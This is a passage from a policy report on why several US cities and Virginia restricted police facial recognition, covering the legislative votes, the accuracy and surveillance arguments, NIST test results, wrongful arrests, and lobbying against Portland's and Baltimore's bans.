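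### Virginia's unanimous vote

In November 2019 two gang detectives in Norfolk, Virginia, answered an advertisement for a free trial of Clearview AI. Over the next three months, Norfolk police used it in about 20 investigations and made nine arrests with its help. A sergeant recommended paying $4,000 a year for two subscriptions. Chief Larry Boone refused and told his officers to stop, because he thought the public should discuss the technology first.

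The Virginian-Pilot, a local newspaper, uncovered the trial in an investigation that Government Technology also published as *Norfolk, Va., PD Used Facial Recognition, Not Even Officials Knew*. While the purchase was pending, the sergeant told the company that the "inquisition from the news reporter is slowing things up", though Boone denied that the paper's questions had influenced him. Five of the eight council members, including the mayor, said they first heard about Clearview from the reporter.

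So did Lashrecse Aird, a Democrat in the state's House of Delegates. In early 2020 she had proposed a study of facial recognition and artificial intelligence, but her bill died in committee. In 2021 she proposed a bill, which she said was a response to the Norfolk investigation, to require local police to get approval from their city or county government before using facial recognition. According to Government Technology's *Virginia Lawmakers Vote to Restrict Police Biometric Tech*, she had considered an outright ban but chose what she called a "half measure" because she expected resistance in the Senate.

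Instead, the Senate made her bill stricter. The House had passed it 100–0 on 21 January, according to the legislative history in VPAP's *HB2031* (2021). On 16 February the Senate accepted amendments from Ryan McDougle, a Republican, that moved the decision from local governments to the state legislature. It passed the amended bill 39–0 the same day, and the House agreed 99–0 two days later. McDougle said he wanted to avoid a "hodgepodge" of local rules and worried that poor or manipulated pictures would produce false matches.

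The resulting moratorium, Virginia General Assembly's *HB2031* (2021), forbids local and campus police to "purchase or deploy" facial recognition until the legislature passes a law that expressly allows it. Any such law must also give the police department "exclusive control" over its system. EPIC's *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) concluded that this condition ruled out Clearview and other commercial products. Aird called the law "a de facto ban".

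The State Police were exempt. They had told the Virginian-Pilot they hadn't used Clearview, but six troopers had downloaded trial accounts, and four of the accounts had been in use for about five months, iNFOnews reports.

Aird wrote the bill because of the exposure in Norfolk, but McDougle's reasons for toughening it had little to do with secrecy. The issue appealed to both parties for different reasons. Aird emphasised the misidentification of Black and brown people, while McDougle spoke of protecting data unique to each person. The libertarian Tenth Amendment Center (2021) liked the bill because it would leave local police with less facial recognition data to pass to federal agencies.

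The unanimous votes are weaker evidence of support than they look, because the bill's most likely opponents didn't know what was in it. Police lobbyists "provided little resistance", according to The Progress-Index (2021). John Jones, the director of the Virginia Sheriffs' Association, said afterwards that he thought the legislature had passed Aird's original version. His group had found local approval acceptable, according to Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology*. The association then asked Governor Ralph Northam to require another vote the following year. Northam requested only an airport exemption, which the legislature approved in April by 99–1 and 40–0.

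Some police departments stood to lose a facial recognition system they were using. Fredericksburg police had used one shared by 14 agencies around Washington, including in a rape case that January. State senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored the 2022 law that replaced the moratorium with rules permitting use, later said the legislature had not sufficiently discussed or vetted McDougle's amendments, according to Governing's *How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*. Surovell had an interest in describing the earlier law as rushed, but it did pass only two days after the amendment. The speed helped Aird get a stronger law than she had thought possible, and it gave police and sheriffs a grievance to bring to the next session.

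### Milwaukee police admit they are still searching

The wave of bans was long over by April 2025, when Milwaukee police told the city's Fire and Police Commission that they wanted a contract with Biometrica. The company would give them free facial recognition software in exchange for 2.5 million booking photographs. The police also admitted that other agencies had been running searches for them for two or three years, according to Morales and Gutierrez in *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*.

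Opposition formed quickly. The ACLU of Wisconsin (2025) asked the city council for a pause of at least two years on all new surveillance technology, and for rules on the equipment the police already had. In May, 11 of the 15 council members sent police chief Jeffrey Norman a letter opposing the plan, according to the television station TMJ4, though Kilmer, a reporter at the news site Urban Milwaukee, counts ten. WPR reports that they wanted him to bring the council a "carefully-considered Standard Operating Procedure" if he went ahead anyway.

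The mayor backed the police, according to *Council, Community Groups Oppose MPD’s Facial Recognition Plans* (Jannene, 2025). In July the Milwaukee Equal Rights Commission (2025) wrote to Norman that it had voted unanimously against any police use of facial recognition.

The searches went on, and council members who opposed them had little power to intervene. Act 12, a 2023 state law, had transferred control of police policy from the Fire and Police Commission to the chief. At least ten council members had signed the letter, enough to change a policy under that law. However, *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) explains that the police had no written policy on facial recognition for the council to amend. Norman later said that he was "slow walking" the policy to hear more opinions, but the delay also prevented the council from intervening.

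On 5 February 2026, more than 60 residents came to a commission meeting and testified for over three hours. Many talked about the federal immigration crackdown in neighbouring Minnesota, where federal agents had killed two people and were using facial recognition to identify detainees, according to Isiah Holmes of the news site Wisconsin Examiner. They feared that federal agencies would obtain any data Milwaukee collected.

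Amanda Merkwae of the ACLU of Wisconsin said it took five months and a threat to sue before she learned that the police department did not track its facial recognition requests in individual investigations. She then asked for records of 16 cases that the police had cited in presentations about the technology's value. In a handful of them, the police reports never mentioned facial recognition.

Commissioner Krissie Fung asked whether the practice was still going on. Inspector Paul Lough replied that the police were currently using it as needed. Another commissioner, Bree Spencer, said she had not known that and told the police, "My trust is diminished." The commission could no longer write policy but could still issue directives to the chief, and three members openly discussed ordering him to stop.

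Norman acted first. The next day his department announced that he would ban its members from using facial recognition and would not acquire any for the time being. The department still called the technology useful but said that "public trust is far more valuable" and mentioned public concern "in light of national circumstances". The police union objected that the city could have introduced safeguards without taking the tool away, according to KFIZ's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*.

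Norman banned the searches himself, which avoided an order from the commission and kept the rule under his control. WUWM (2026) reports that the ban lasts at least until the department completes a formal policy. That policy could permit the searches again. The ACLU of Wisconsin welcomed the decision but warned that it must not become a "hollow gesture".

Police departments' internal orders can also be hard to enforce. In Raleigh, North Carolina, officers kept using Clearview after their department had forbidden it, according to company records cited in the Virginian-Pilot's investigation.

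The directive gave campaigners neither the general pause nor the surveillance rules that the ACLU had requested. In June 2026 the council used its power over police policy for the first time, but on a measure against possible abuse by immigration agents (Jannene, 2026, *Council Uses Authority To Change Police Policy For First Time*). In October it moved to control the department's licence plate cameras (Jannene, 2026, *Council Moves to Take Control Of Police Department Use of Flock Cameras*).

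The ban did not undo earlier searches either. In September, courts were still handling cases that involved them, and some defence lawyers were questioning the searches' accuracy and what the police had disclosed (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice*).

### Why exposure moved officials

In debates about facial recognition, the police usually have the advantage of experience, because they can describe crimes it helped them solve, while council members must judge error rates they can't check. Ferguson's comparison with mistaken eyewitnesses was a serious answer to the complaint about accuracy. But it didn't address why officials had told the New Orleans council that the city had no such technology, which council members could object to without any technical knowledge.

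Jay Banks, a New Orleans council member, had opposed facial recognition in the summer because it misidentified people. When The Lens told him about the police's admission, he said he was disappointed that they might be using the technology and that the council had been told they weren't.

This kind of scandal was more likely when detectives used someone else's facial recognition software, because their department could truthfully deny owning any. Bruce Hamilton, a lawyer with the ACLU of Louisiana, called this a "distinction without a difference".

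Exposure also divided officials from the police, because the police had not told many of them that they were using facial recognition. Those not told included most of Norfolk's council, a New Orleans council member's staff and Milwaukee's commissioners. Police chiefs did not always defend their officers' actions either. Norfolk's chief, Boone, ended the trial there, and the chief in nearby Virginia Beach ordered his officers to stop using Clearview after the department learned that ten detectives had used it.

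The usual compromise, in which the police keep the technology and write rules for it, also became harder to defend. Officers in New Orleans and Milwaukee had requested searches for years without written rules, so a promise to write some was less convincing. Spencer no longer thought the technology's quality mattered, and said the strength of public opposition would decide the question for her even if the technology were "the best thing ever".

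Still, exposure was often not enough. Webster revealed the Minneapolis-area sheriff's system more than four years before the city's ban, though the council had no authority over the sheriff. Milwaukee's police admitted to borrowed searches in April 2025 but did not stop them until ten months later. By then, commissioners had learned that the police were still running them, and events in Minnesota had given residents a more immediate reason to fear the searches.

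National news about Clearview had even less effect on most cities. In January 2020 The New York Times reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview's app within about a year. Only around 16 local governments passed bans in 2020 and 2021 combined.

### Did campaigns need a local event?

In 2021, organisers told Motherboard they thought bans had not spread further partly because momentum fades quickly without a tragedy or direct evidence that the technology has harmed local people. The yearly counts fit this view, since new bans peaked in 2020 and had stopped by 2022.

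Protests and exposure explain the first bans less well. San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland acted in 2019 without a recent police killing or a newly exposed secret programme, but their police had little or nothing to give up. A local event seems to have mattered most where officers were already using facial recognition and their chiefs could argue that a ban would deprive them of leads. This conclusion is tentative because all four campaigns discussed here succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often a similar scandal failed to produce a ban.

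At the Milwaukee hearing, an inspector's answer to a direct question was enough to turn commissioners against the department, at a time when residents were already alarmed by what federal agents were doing in the next state. No one had to show that a false match had put a city resident in jail, or point to any other local tragedy.

In every case, someone had also prepared before the decisive moment. Minneapolis had a coalition with a proposal it could narrow, and New Orleans had a draft ordinance. Aird had spent several legislative sessions trying to get her colleagues' attention. In Milwaukee, the Milwaukee Turners, a civic group, had been discussing facial recognition for almost five years. In early 2024 the group began studying what powers the Fire and Police Commission still had under Act 12. The commission could still order the chief to stop using facial recognition when residents packed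 the room two years later.

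## Which arguments persuaded lawmakers, and which wore out?

Campaigners used much the same four arguments everywhere, often several in one speech. But the arguments depend on different facts, some of which changed after the bans passed.

- The accuracy argument: facial recognition makes mistakes, and makes more of them with women and people of colour. Police act on its results. Using it therefore puts some residents at greater risk of wrongful arrest, so the city should not use it.
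- The surveillance argument: the software lets a government identify anyone in public, cheaply and without their knowledge. People who expect this will be less willing to protest, worship or visit a clinic. A city should therefore refuse it even if it never makes a mistake.
- The secrecy argument: police used the software without telling the council or the public. Nobody can supervise a practice they don't know about, and promises from the people who hid it are worth little. The council should therefore forbid it, at least until outsiders can enforce some rules.
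- The early-action argument: few police departments depend on the software yet, and taking it away will be much harder once they do. The council should therefore ban it before it spreads.

### The reasons lawmakers gave

Boston's council based its ban mainly on concerns about accuracy. Its June 2020 ordinance describes facial recognition as "less accurate for African American and AAPI [Asian American and Pacific Islander] faces". In *Report of Committee Chair*, Edwards (2020) recommended the ban as protection from the technology's "unreliable and discriminatory tendencies".

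The police agreed with the criticism. Commissioner William Gross said at a hearing that the technology was unreliable and his department didn't use it, according to GBH's *Boston Lawmakers Vote to Ban Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Sophos' *Boston bans government use of facial recognition* quotes him as saying, "Until this technology is 100%, I'm not interested in it." Police representatives later reviewed the draft with the committee and wanted to be sure they could keep BriefCam, a program for searching and summarising video, with its facial recognition switched off. The council then passed the ban unanimously. Councillors and police could agree that the technology was inaccurate, but Gross's objection would no longer apply if it became accurate enough.

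Other officials spoke as if the problem might be temporary. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored San Francisco's ban, called the technology "not ready for prime time", according to *San Francisco bans facial recognition use by police and govt* (2019). In Identity Week's *Oakland bans use of facial recognition technology*, Rebecca Kaplan praised her colleagues for understanding the technology's flaws "at this time". Ted Wheeler, the mayor of Portland, Oregon, said in a city statement that the city's bans were necessary until developers produced technologies that did not discriminate.

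Portland's council had already conceded, in the findings of *Prohibit the acquisition and use of Face Recognition Technologies by City bureaus*, that tests for bias "show progress". Its ban on city use lasts only until the city adopts a general framework for privacy and data, so it is closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban.

San Francisco's supervisors gave different reasons in the law from the one Peskin gave reporters. In the findings of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), they warned that the technology would "exacerbate racial injustice" and threaten people's ability to live "free of continuous government monitoring". The findings don't mention accuracy. The ACLU's Matt Cagle pointed to China's use of facial recognition to track and control populations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial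 recognition technology tools* (2019).

The sponsors of Berkeley's ban made the surveillance argument most fully. In their proposal, they argued that a warrant must name the person or thing police want to search, which is impossible when software scans everyone. They also cited evidence that Bay Area authorities, including San Francisco's police, had compiled files on more than 100,000 people by the 1970s, among them civil rights demonstrators and union members. Facial recognition could do that decades-long work in hours.

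The City of Somerville ordinance mentions errors, biased databases and the effect on free speech, and describes the technology's benefits as "few and speculative". Ben Ewen-Campen, its sponsor, later told Governing that he had seen facial recognition spreading between cities with little public debate. He thought blocking it quickly was more important than waiting for councillors to write a more nuanced policy.

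### What the early studies measured

The best-known study behind the accuracy argument is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which San Francisco's coalition cited. It tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Light-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two standard collections of test photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set from pictures of African and European members of parliament. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

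A 2019 study found that Amazon's software mistook women for men 19 per cent of the time. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Somerville Becomes First East Coast Community to Consider Ban* cited this as evidence for Somerville's proposed ban.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence against face recognition software, which the studies had not tested. A company's software could classify sex badly and still recognise faces well.

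The ACLU's 2018 test did involve recognition, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress. The ACLU's Northern California affiliate ran a similar test in 2019 that falsely matched 26 of California's 120 legislators, according to ACLU California Action's *SB 1038 (Bradford) Frequently Asked Questions*. Politicians could easily understand the results because the misidentified people were politicians, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. But each test gave only a single count, which depends on how similar two faces must be before the tester accepts a match. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people who are in the database.

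Grother and colleagues did the first large study of the question for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that tests the industry's products. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They counted false positives, where software links photographs of two different people, separately from false negatives, where it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

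False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. In the immigration photographs, they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In American mugshots, they were highest for American Indians, and higher for Black and Asian people than for white people. Women had more false positives than men. False negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of three, and in the mugshots they were lowest for white and Black people.

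Campaigners were right that many products had a serious racial disparity, but some overstated it. In 2022 ACLU California Action wrote that NIST had found Asian and Black people to be "100 times more likely" than white men to be misidentified. That figure was near the worst end of a wide range, and some highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives.

The figures also apply less directly to police searches than the debate suggested. In an investigation, police often set no threshold, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whatever the race of the person they are looking for and even if that person is not in the database. Grother and colleagues concluded that differences in the algorithm's false positive rate do not matter in such searches, because the result depends on how well a person picks from the list. They cited evidence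 that people often do this badly, and that their performance can depend on their own race and sex and those of the faces.

### What newer tests show

The best facial recognition products have become very accurate with good photographs. In a February 2023 NIST test, the top algorithm found the correct match 99.88 per cent of the time in a database of 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had cut its errors in matching visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry.

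Racial differences in false alarm rates now depend heavily on the product. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes an algorithm that gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and 19 times as often for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST cautions that these ratios partly reflect its test database, which contains more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, giving the software more chances to find a lookalike for an East Asian woman. But that imbalance is far too small to explain a 200-fold gap.

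Police pictures are often much worse than the ones in these tests. One algorithm's error rate was 0.18 per cent when it compared mugshots with mugshots, and 7.1 per cent when the pictures resembled those from surveillance or cash-machine cameras, according to a law review article cited by Governing. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with computer-generated faces, found that errors rose as picture quality fell, and rose more for marginalised race and gender groups. Most of the errors were missed matches, though, and the highest false negative rates were about 20 times the highest false positive rates.

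NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches come mainly from real resemblance between two people's faces and occur even with pristine photographs. How police prepare a picture also matters. The paper on the 2025 experiment mentions an officer who pasted features from sharp photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect before running the search.

### Wrongful arrests

Wrongful arrests showed lawmakers the harm a false match could do. Before Boston's vote, Michelle Wu, a sponsor of the ban, cited reports of the first known case. Detroit police had wrongly accused Robert Williams, a Black man, after the software matched him to recorded footage.

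The highest current count of people wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false facial recognition match is fifteen, from Biometric Update's June 2026 report on Robert Dillon, *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. ACLU of Georgia's *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* lists fourteen, including a Ms Williams, who lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine as of March 2026.

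These figures are all minimums, because people can't challenge a search they never learn about. The ACLU found that some Milwaukee police reports left the searches out. Nobody has a national total of searches, so we can't work out from these cases how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

The cases also raise the question of whether to blame the software or the police. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* summarises allegations that officers relied on matches without corroborating them, significantly harming at least eight people. The Federation of American Scientists describes such errors as "as much human as machine". Better software would help by putting fewer innocent people at the top of the list, but officers could still fail to check their alibis.

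Wrongful arrests can also lead to stricter rules instead of a ban. After three in Detroit, a 2024 settlement tightened controls on police use of facial recognition. Detroit police now run 91 per cent fewer facial recognition searches than in 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). The city reduced the danger without a ban, as opponents of bans say is possible.

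Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are Black, but Dillon is white. Biometric Update suggests that more cases like his could weaken the claim of racial bias while making a wider range of people angry about the errors.

### Why accuracy does not answer the surveillance argument

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a live system scans 100,000 passers-by, two of whom are on a watchlist. It recognises both and gives one false alert for every 10,000 other faces. That makes about ten false alerts and two correct ones, so about five in six alerts point to the wrong person, even though the system raises no alert for 99.99 per cent of the people who are not on the watchlist.

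| False alert rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Faces scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 2 | 17% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 2 | 67% | 100,000 |
| None | 0 | 2 | 100% | 100,000 |

Suppose half the passers-by belong to a group whose false alert rate is ten times that of the other half. If the overall rate is still one in 10,000, about nine of the ten false alerts will fall on that group. The accuracy argument weakens if the software becomes fairer, which would spread the mistakes evenly, or more accurate, which would remove most of them.

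The last column is the same in every row because even a perfect system scans 99,998 people whom the police have no reason to look for. If the database contained everyone's driver's licence photograph, the system could also record who each of them was and where they went, and a more accurate system would do this better. ACLU California Action could therefore argue both that facial recognition was "notoriously inaccurate" and that even a perfectly accurate version did not belong on police body cameras.

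The surveillance argument is weaker against a single search after a crime, which starts with one suspect's picture. Oakland's police relied on this distinction when they offered to give up live use but keep searches. Campaigners reply that police can also analyse recorded footage, so a ban on live use alone wouldn't stop them from identifying everyone in a protest crowd the next day.

### What police and their supporters answered

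Shaun Ferguson, the New Orleans police superintendent, defended facial recognition, his "tool in the toolbox," by saying it was never the sole reason for an arrest. This defense assumes that the software makes mistakes and that detectives will catch them.

Evidence for the benefits was often weak. New Orleans allowed facial recognition searches again in 2022, and Governing reported the next year that the city's police had received approval for ten. Four produced possible matches, and two of those cases led to an arrest or a warrant. A police spokeswoman said that even in those two, officers had identified the person through further investigation or a separate case. These numbers give little support to the claim that a city needs the technology to control violent crime, though they are too small to show that it is useless.

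Campaigners had more trouble answering the argument that facial recognition helps find victims, because few politicians want to vote against identifying an abused child. This argument often led to exceptions. Vermont loosened its near-total ban in 2021 for investigations of child sex crimes, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Madison had already exempted human trafficking cases from its ban. Virginia's 2022 law lets police identify missing people, the dead, and people who can't identify themselves.

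Opponents of early bans also argued that people get used to new technology. Scott Surovell, the Virginia senator, compared the reaction to facial recognition with the suspicion he thought people must have felt when police first used radar to measure cars' speed. Adam Schwartz of EFF drew the opposite lesson from DNA sampling, telling Governing that police at first took samples only from people convicted of heinous crimes and later from people arrested for misdemeanours. Both comparisons support the prediction that police use will grow once it starts, but only Schwartz treats that as a reason to stop it.

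### What the public thought

National polls showed less distrust of police facial recognition than campaigners expressed. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of American adults trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. The figure was 61 per cent for white adults and 43 per cent for Black adults. When Pew asked in late 2021 about widespread police use, 46 per cent thought it would be good for society, 27 per cent thought it would be bad and 27 per cent were unsure.

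Local opinion may have been different. When Somerville was considering its ban, the ACLU of Massachusetts, which was campaigning for it, said the state's voters agreed that basic rights needed to be protected from face surveillance. The Pew results suggest that campaigners won by persuading councils in particular cities rather than by relying on majority support nationwide. The racial gap also helps explain why arguments about bias mattered to council members who represented many Black residents.

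These polls didn't test which argument changed people's minds. Statements by lawmakers are the best available evidence of that, though politicians may give the reason that is easiest to defend in public rather than the one that persuaded them.

### Did the bias argument leave the bans exposed?

By 2022 vendors could point to better results. NIST had found large gains in accuracy across the industry, and the Department of Homeland Security had just reported little variation by skin tone or sex. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal reported that such studies had eased lawmakers' reservations. But the evidence was still mixed. In the same month as the Homeland Security results, the General Services Administration reported that major products disproportionately failed to match African Americans in its tests.

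The accuracy argument wore out most clearly in Virginia. Ryan McDougle had toughened the state's 2021 moratorium partly because he feared false matches. The following year's law addressed that fear by requiring products to score at least 98 per cent in a NIST test, turning an objection to the technology into a standard vendors could meet.

Elsewhere, crime seems to have mattered more than test scores in politicians' decisions to end the restrictions, although better accuracy removed one reason for keeping them. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen by 67 per cent over two years when Ferguson asked the council to lift its ban, and he argued that police needed technology to solve those killings. In California, an ACLU lawyer said that news reports about shop thefts had made it harder to extend the body-camera moratorium.

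Boston and Portland kept their bans in 2022 when other places reversed course, even though their officials had relied heavily on bias as an argument for banning the technology. A ban can stay in place after the argument that won it loses force, because someone still has to propose repeal and find the votes.

Campaigners reply that bias was never their whole case, and documents from the time support them. In 2019 Berkeley's sponsors warned against dismissing the errors as "merely an engineering or temporary problem". EFF told supporters in *No Face Surveillance in Somerville* that the technology threatened privacy and expression "regardless of our race or gender". Bias was also only one of three objections when Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020) called face surveillance "dystopian, biased, anti-democratic" in *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston*.

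Still, officials often repeated the part about accuracy and left out the rest. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) warned that, in the wider debate, concentrating on fixing the technology kept people from asking whether anyone should use it at all.

Some campaigners argued that facial recognition would always be biased. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance told the New Orleans council that developers would never fix the problem "as long as racism is around", according to The Lens. This argument was risky because tests could disprove it. NIST had already found in 2019 that several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the disparities depend partly on developers' choices.

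A stronger version of the racial argument is about how police use the software. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared testing the software for bias to trying to solve police brutality "by checking the gun isn't racist". Governing cites testimony that San Diego's police had used facial recognition up to two and a half times more often on Black people, a disparity that would remain even if the algorithm treated every face equally.

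The secrecy and early-action arguments can also wear out. Police can answer the secrecy argument by disclosing their searches and writing a policy, as New Orleans police had offered to do before the 2020 vote. The early-action argument no longer works once detectives rely on the software. The surveillance argument does not have this weakness, and it still had force in Milwaukee in 2026, years after the best products had become highly accurate. Residents there feared federal immigration agents and would have been more frightened by a correct match than by a false one.

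## How did companies and police oppose the bans?

The first city bans cost technology companies little, because they covered only government agencies and most of the affected police departments hadn't bought facial recognition. Portland, Oregon, threatened more of the companies' business by proposing to ban it in shops, banks and hotels as well, and Amazon paid lobbyists to fight that law. Elsewhere, Microsoft backed rules that would let police keep using the technology, and the Security Industry Association (SIA) made much the same arguments against bans in each city. Police departments objected for their own reasons, and city councils usually conceded more to them than to companies.

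### Amazon in Portland

Portland's proposal began as a ban on use by city agencies and later grew to cover private businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon launches low-key campaign to derail Portland face-scanning law*. Jo Ann Hardesty, a commissioner on the city council, led the effort.

Amazon had never lobbied Portland's government before. GeekWire reported, citing public records, that the company spent $24,000 on lobbying city staff between December 2019 and the vote in September 2020, and that its lobbyists met people from Hardesty's office. By the spring it had contacted four members of the council, according to Input's summary of an investigation by the technology site OneZero. The City of Portland's *Lobbying Registration Report for Q3 2020* (2020) lists four lobbyists for Amazon, all from one local firm, and five for the ACLU of Oregon, one of whom used to work in the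 mayor's office. The report doesn't show which issues they lobbied on, so some may have been working on other matters, but Amazon doesn't seem to have had an overwhelming presence at City Hall.

Salon's *Why Amazon tried to thwart Portland’s historic facial recognition ban* (2020) reports that Amazon opposed the ban because it was worried other local governments would copy it. Hardesty told OneZero that the company was "concerned about their bottom line" and would lose sales of equipment that collects data.

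Amazon gave no public testimony and declined to comment to GeekWire, so the best evidence of what it asked for comes from Hardesty, its opponent. She said in May that Amazon hoped to stop the ban or, failing that, "to soften the language so that they can have more wiggle room".

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a more public case in The Oregonian, the main local newspaper. Its article argued that a ban would stop police from finding missing people and identifying victims. Amazon's vice president of public policy sat on the foundation's board, as did people in similar jobs at Microsoft and Apple. That doesn't prove that any of them asked for the article, but the newspaper's readers might have wanted to know about the connection.

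### What other opponents requested

Portland's file of written requests from trade groups also contains a letter from Larry Kirsch, a Portland resident and retired economist who said he had no connection to the industry. Kirsch (2020), in *Comments in OPPOSITION to Portland's Proposed Ordinances on FACIAL RECOGNITION TECHNOLOGY*, shared the city's concerns about privacy and bias but objected that the city had not tested any products. He wanted a temporary moratorium while the city, companies and residents wrote standards that products would have to meet.

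The Portland Business Alliance (the local chamber of commerce) and the Technology Association of Oregon made some of the same points in a joint letter. They asked for a moratorium on surveillance uses only, which would still let customers choose to use facial recognition to check in at a hotel or enter a concert. They also suggested that the city could require products to do well in NIST's tests. They conceded that the technology was "not in wide use in Portland today", which meant that few of their members would have to stop using it.

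The International Biometrics + Identity Association, a trade group for vendors, told the city that NIST's testing "completely debunks" the argument about race and sex. But NIST had found no detectable difference in false positives for some of the best search algorithms, and large differences for many others. The association also wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody in the United States had or was considering building a surveillance system based on facial recognition, though New Orleans police later used live facial recognition on their city's streets.

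| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Port of Portland | Exempt airlines' passenger checks | In an earlier draft, then dropped |
| Oregon Bankers Association | Exempt banks | Refused |
| Business Alliance and Technology Association | Pause surveillance uses only | Refused |
| Security Industry Association | Study private use before making any rules | Refused |
| Bankers, Business Alliance and Technology Association | Remove the right to sue businesses | Refused |
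| Bankers, Business Alliance and Technology Association | Clarify who could sue | Wording changed |

The airport exemption came closest to succeeding. The Port, which runs the airport, said that the software compared a passenger's face with a passport or visa photograph and that most travellers could refuse. Residents saw this as help for federal border officers. Fight for the Future's *Portland Enacts Strongest Facial Recognition Bans in US* (2020) says that activists sent the council more than 100 emails against the exemption. According to a VentureBeat report quoted by Silicon Florist (2020), the version put to the vote no longer contained it. Airlines may still have kept part of what they wanted, because the final law lets a business use facial recognition when it needs it to obey federal law, and the Port had said that federal law required the checks for foreign nationals.

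Business groups had complained that the July draft let anyone "aggrieved" by a violation sue for damages, without saying who that was or what they could recover. The final text is clearer on both points, though the groups are unlikely to have welcomed the result. Only a person "injured by a material violation" can sue, but that person can collect $1,000 for each day of the violation, or actual damages if those are higher.

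### The two ordinances

PDX Privacy, a local group, formed a coalition to support the ban and presented a petition against government use of facial recognition, signed by more than 150 business owners, technologists, workers and residents, according to EFF. Fight for the Future counted over 1,200 signatures in favour of both ordinances, and at least 350 comments emailed to the city in the 24 hours before the vote. Brian Hofer, who had helped write San Francisco's and Oakland's bans, sent a letter supporting the ban from his new organisation, Secure Justice.

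On 9 September 2020 the council passed both ordinances unanimously. No individual business had opposed them in public, by GeekWire's account.

Portland's ordinance covering its own agencies took effect at once, under an emergency clause that cited the "immediate concerns of Black, Indigenous and People of Color". City staff may not buy facial recognition or accept it as a gift, ask anyone outside the city to use it for them, or knowingly let others use it on city property. They may use it to unlock their phones, tag faces on social media and find faces in recordings to blur them. The ordinance also required every city agency to check whether its staff were already using the technology and to report the answer publicly. New Orleans might have discovered its police department's searches sooner if it had had a similar rule.

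The second ordinance, the City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*, took effect on 1 January 2021. It covers businesses that serve the public, such as shops and hotels, but not private homes or clubs. Besides the exception for legal duties, it has exceptions for people unlocking their own devices and for social media applications detecting faces. It doesn't cover public schools, because the city has no authority over them.

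In December 2022, two customers filed the first lawsuit under Portland's ordinance, against the convenience store chain Jacksons. Some of its Portland stores used cameras that kept the door locked when a visitor's face matched that of someone who had committed a crime against a Jacksons store. The customers alleged that the system had scanned them on 5 January 2021, four days after the ban began, according to Stoel Rives' *Class Action Suits Targeting Biometric Information Continue to Seek Large Payouts*. They also alleged that three of the chain's 33 stores in the city used facial recognition, according to InfoLawGroup's *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires*.

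Amazon's lobbying seems to have achieved very little. The mayor's office told Salon that its effect was hard to judge, since the council had just unanimously passed what the office called the strictest ban in the world. The draft might have been even stricter without the lobbying, but nothing in the record suggests this. Amazon lobbied for almost all of the ten months of drafting, so it did not start too late to influence the ban. But Hardesty had made up her mind, and racial justice protests filled the summer before the vote.

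Its fear that other places would copy Portland was only partly justified. The City of Portland's *Privacy protection policies* page still listed both bans in March 2026, but other places were slow to restrict private businesses. Baltimore restricted them in 2021. Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026) reports that Erie County, New York, has since banned private companies from collecting biometric data, after the supermarket chain Wegmans used facial recognition.

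### Baltimore and the time limit

Baltimore's council voted 13–2 on 8 June 2021 for a ban that also covered businesses and private individuals. The two members who voted against it, Yitzy Schleifer and Eric Costello, said the ban would make financial transactions less secure and take away software that hotels used against human trafficking, according to SDM's *Baltimore City Council Votes to Approve Ban on Facial Recognition* (2021). The Security Industry Association (SIA) and other business groups had written to the council committee about useful applications that the ban would prohibit.

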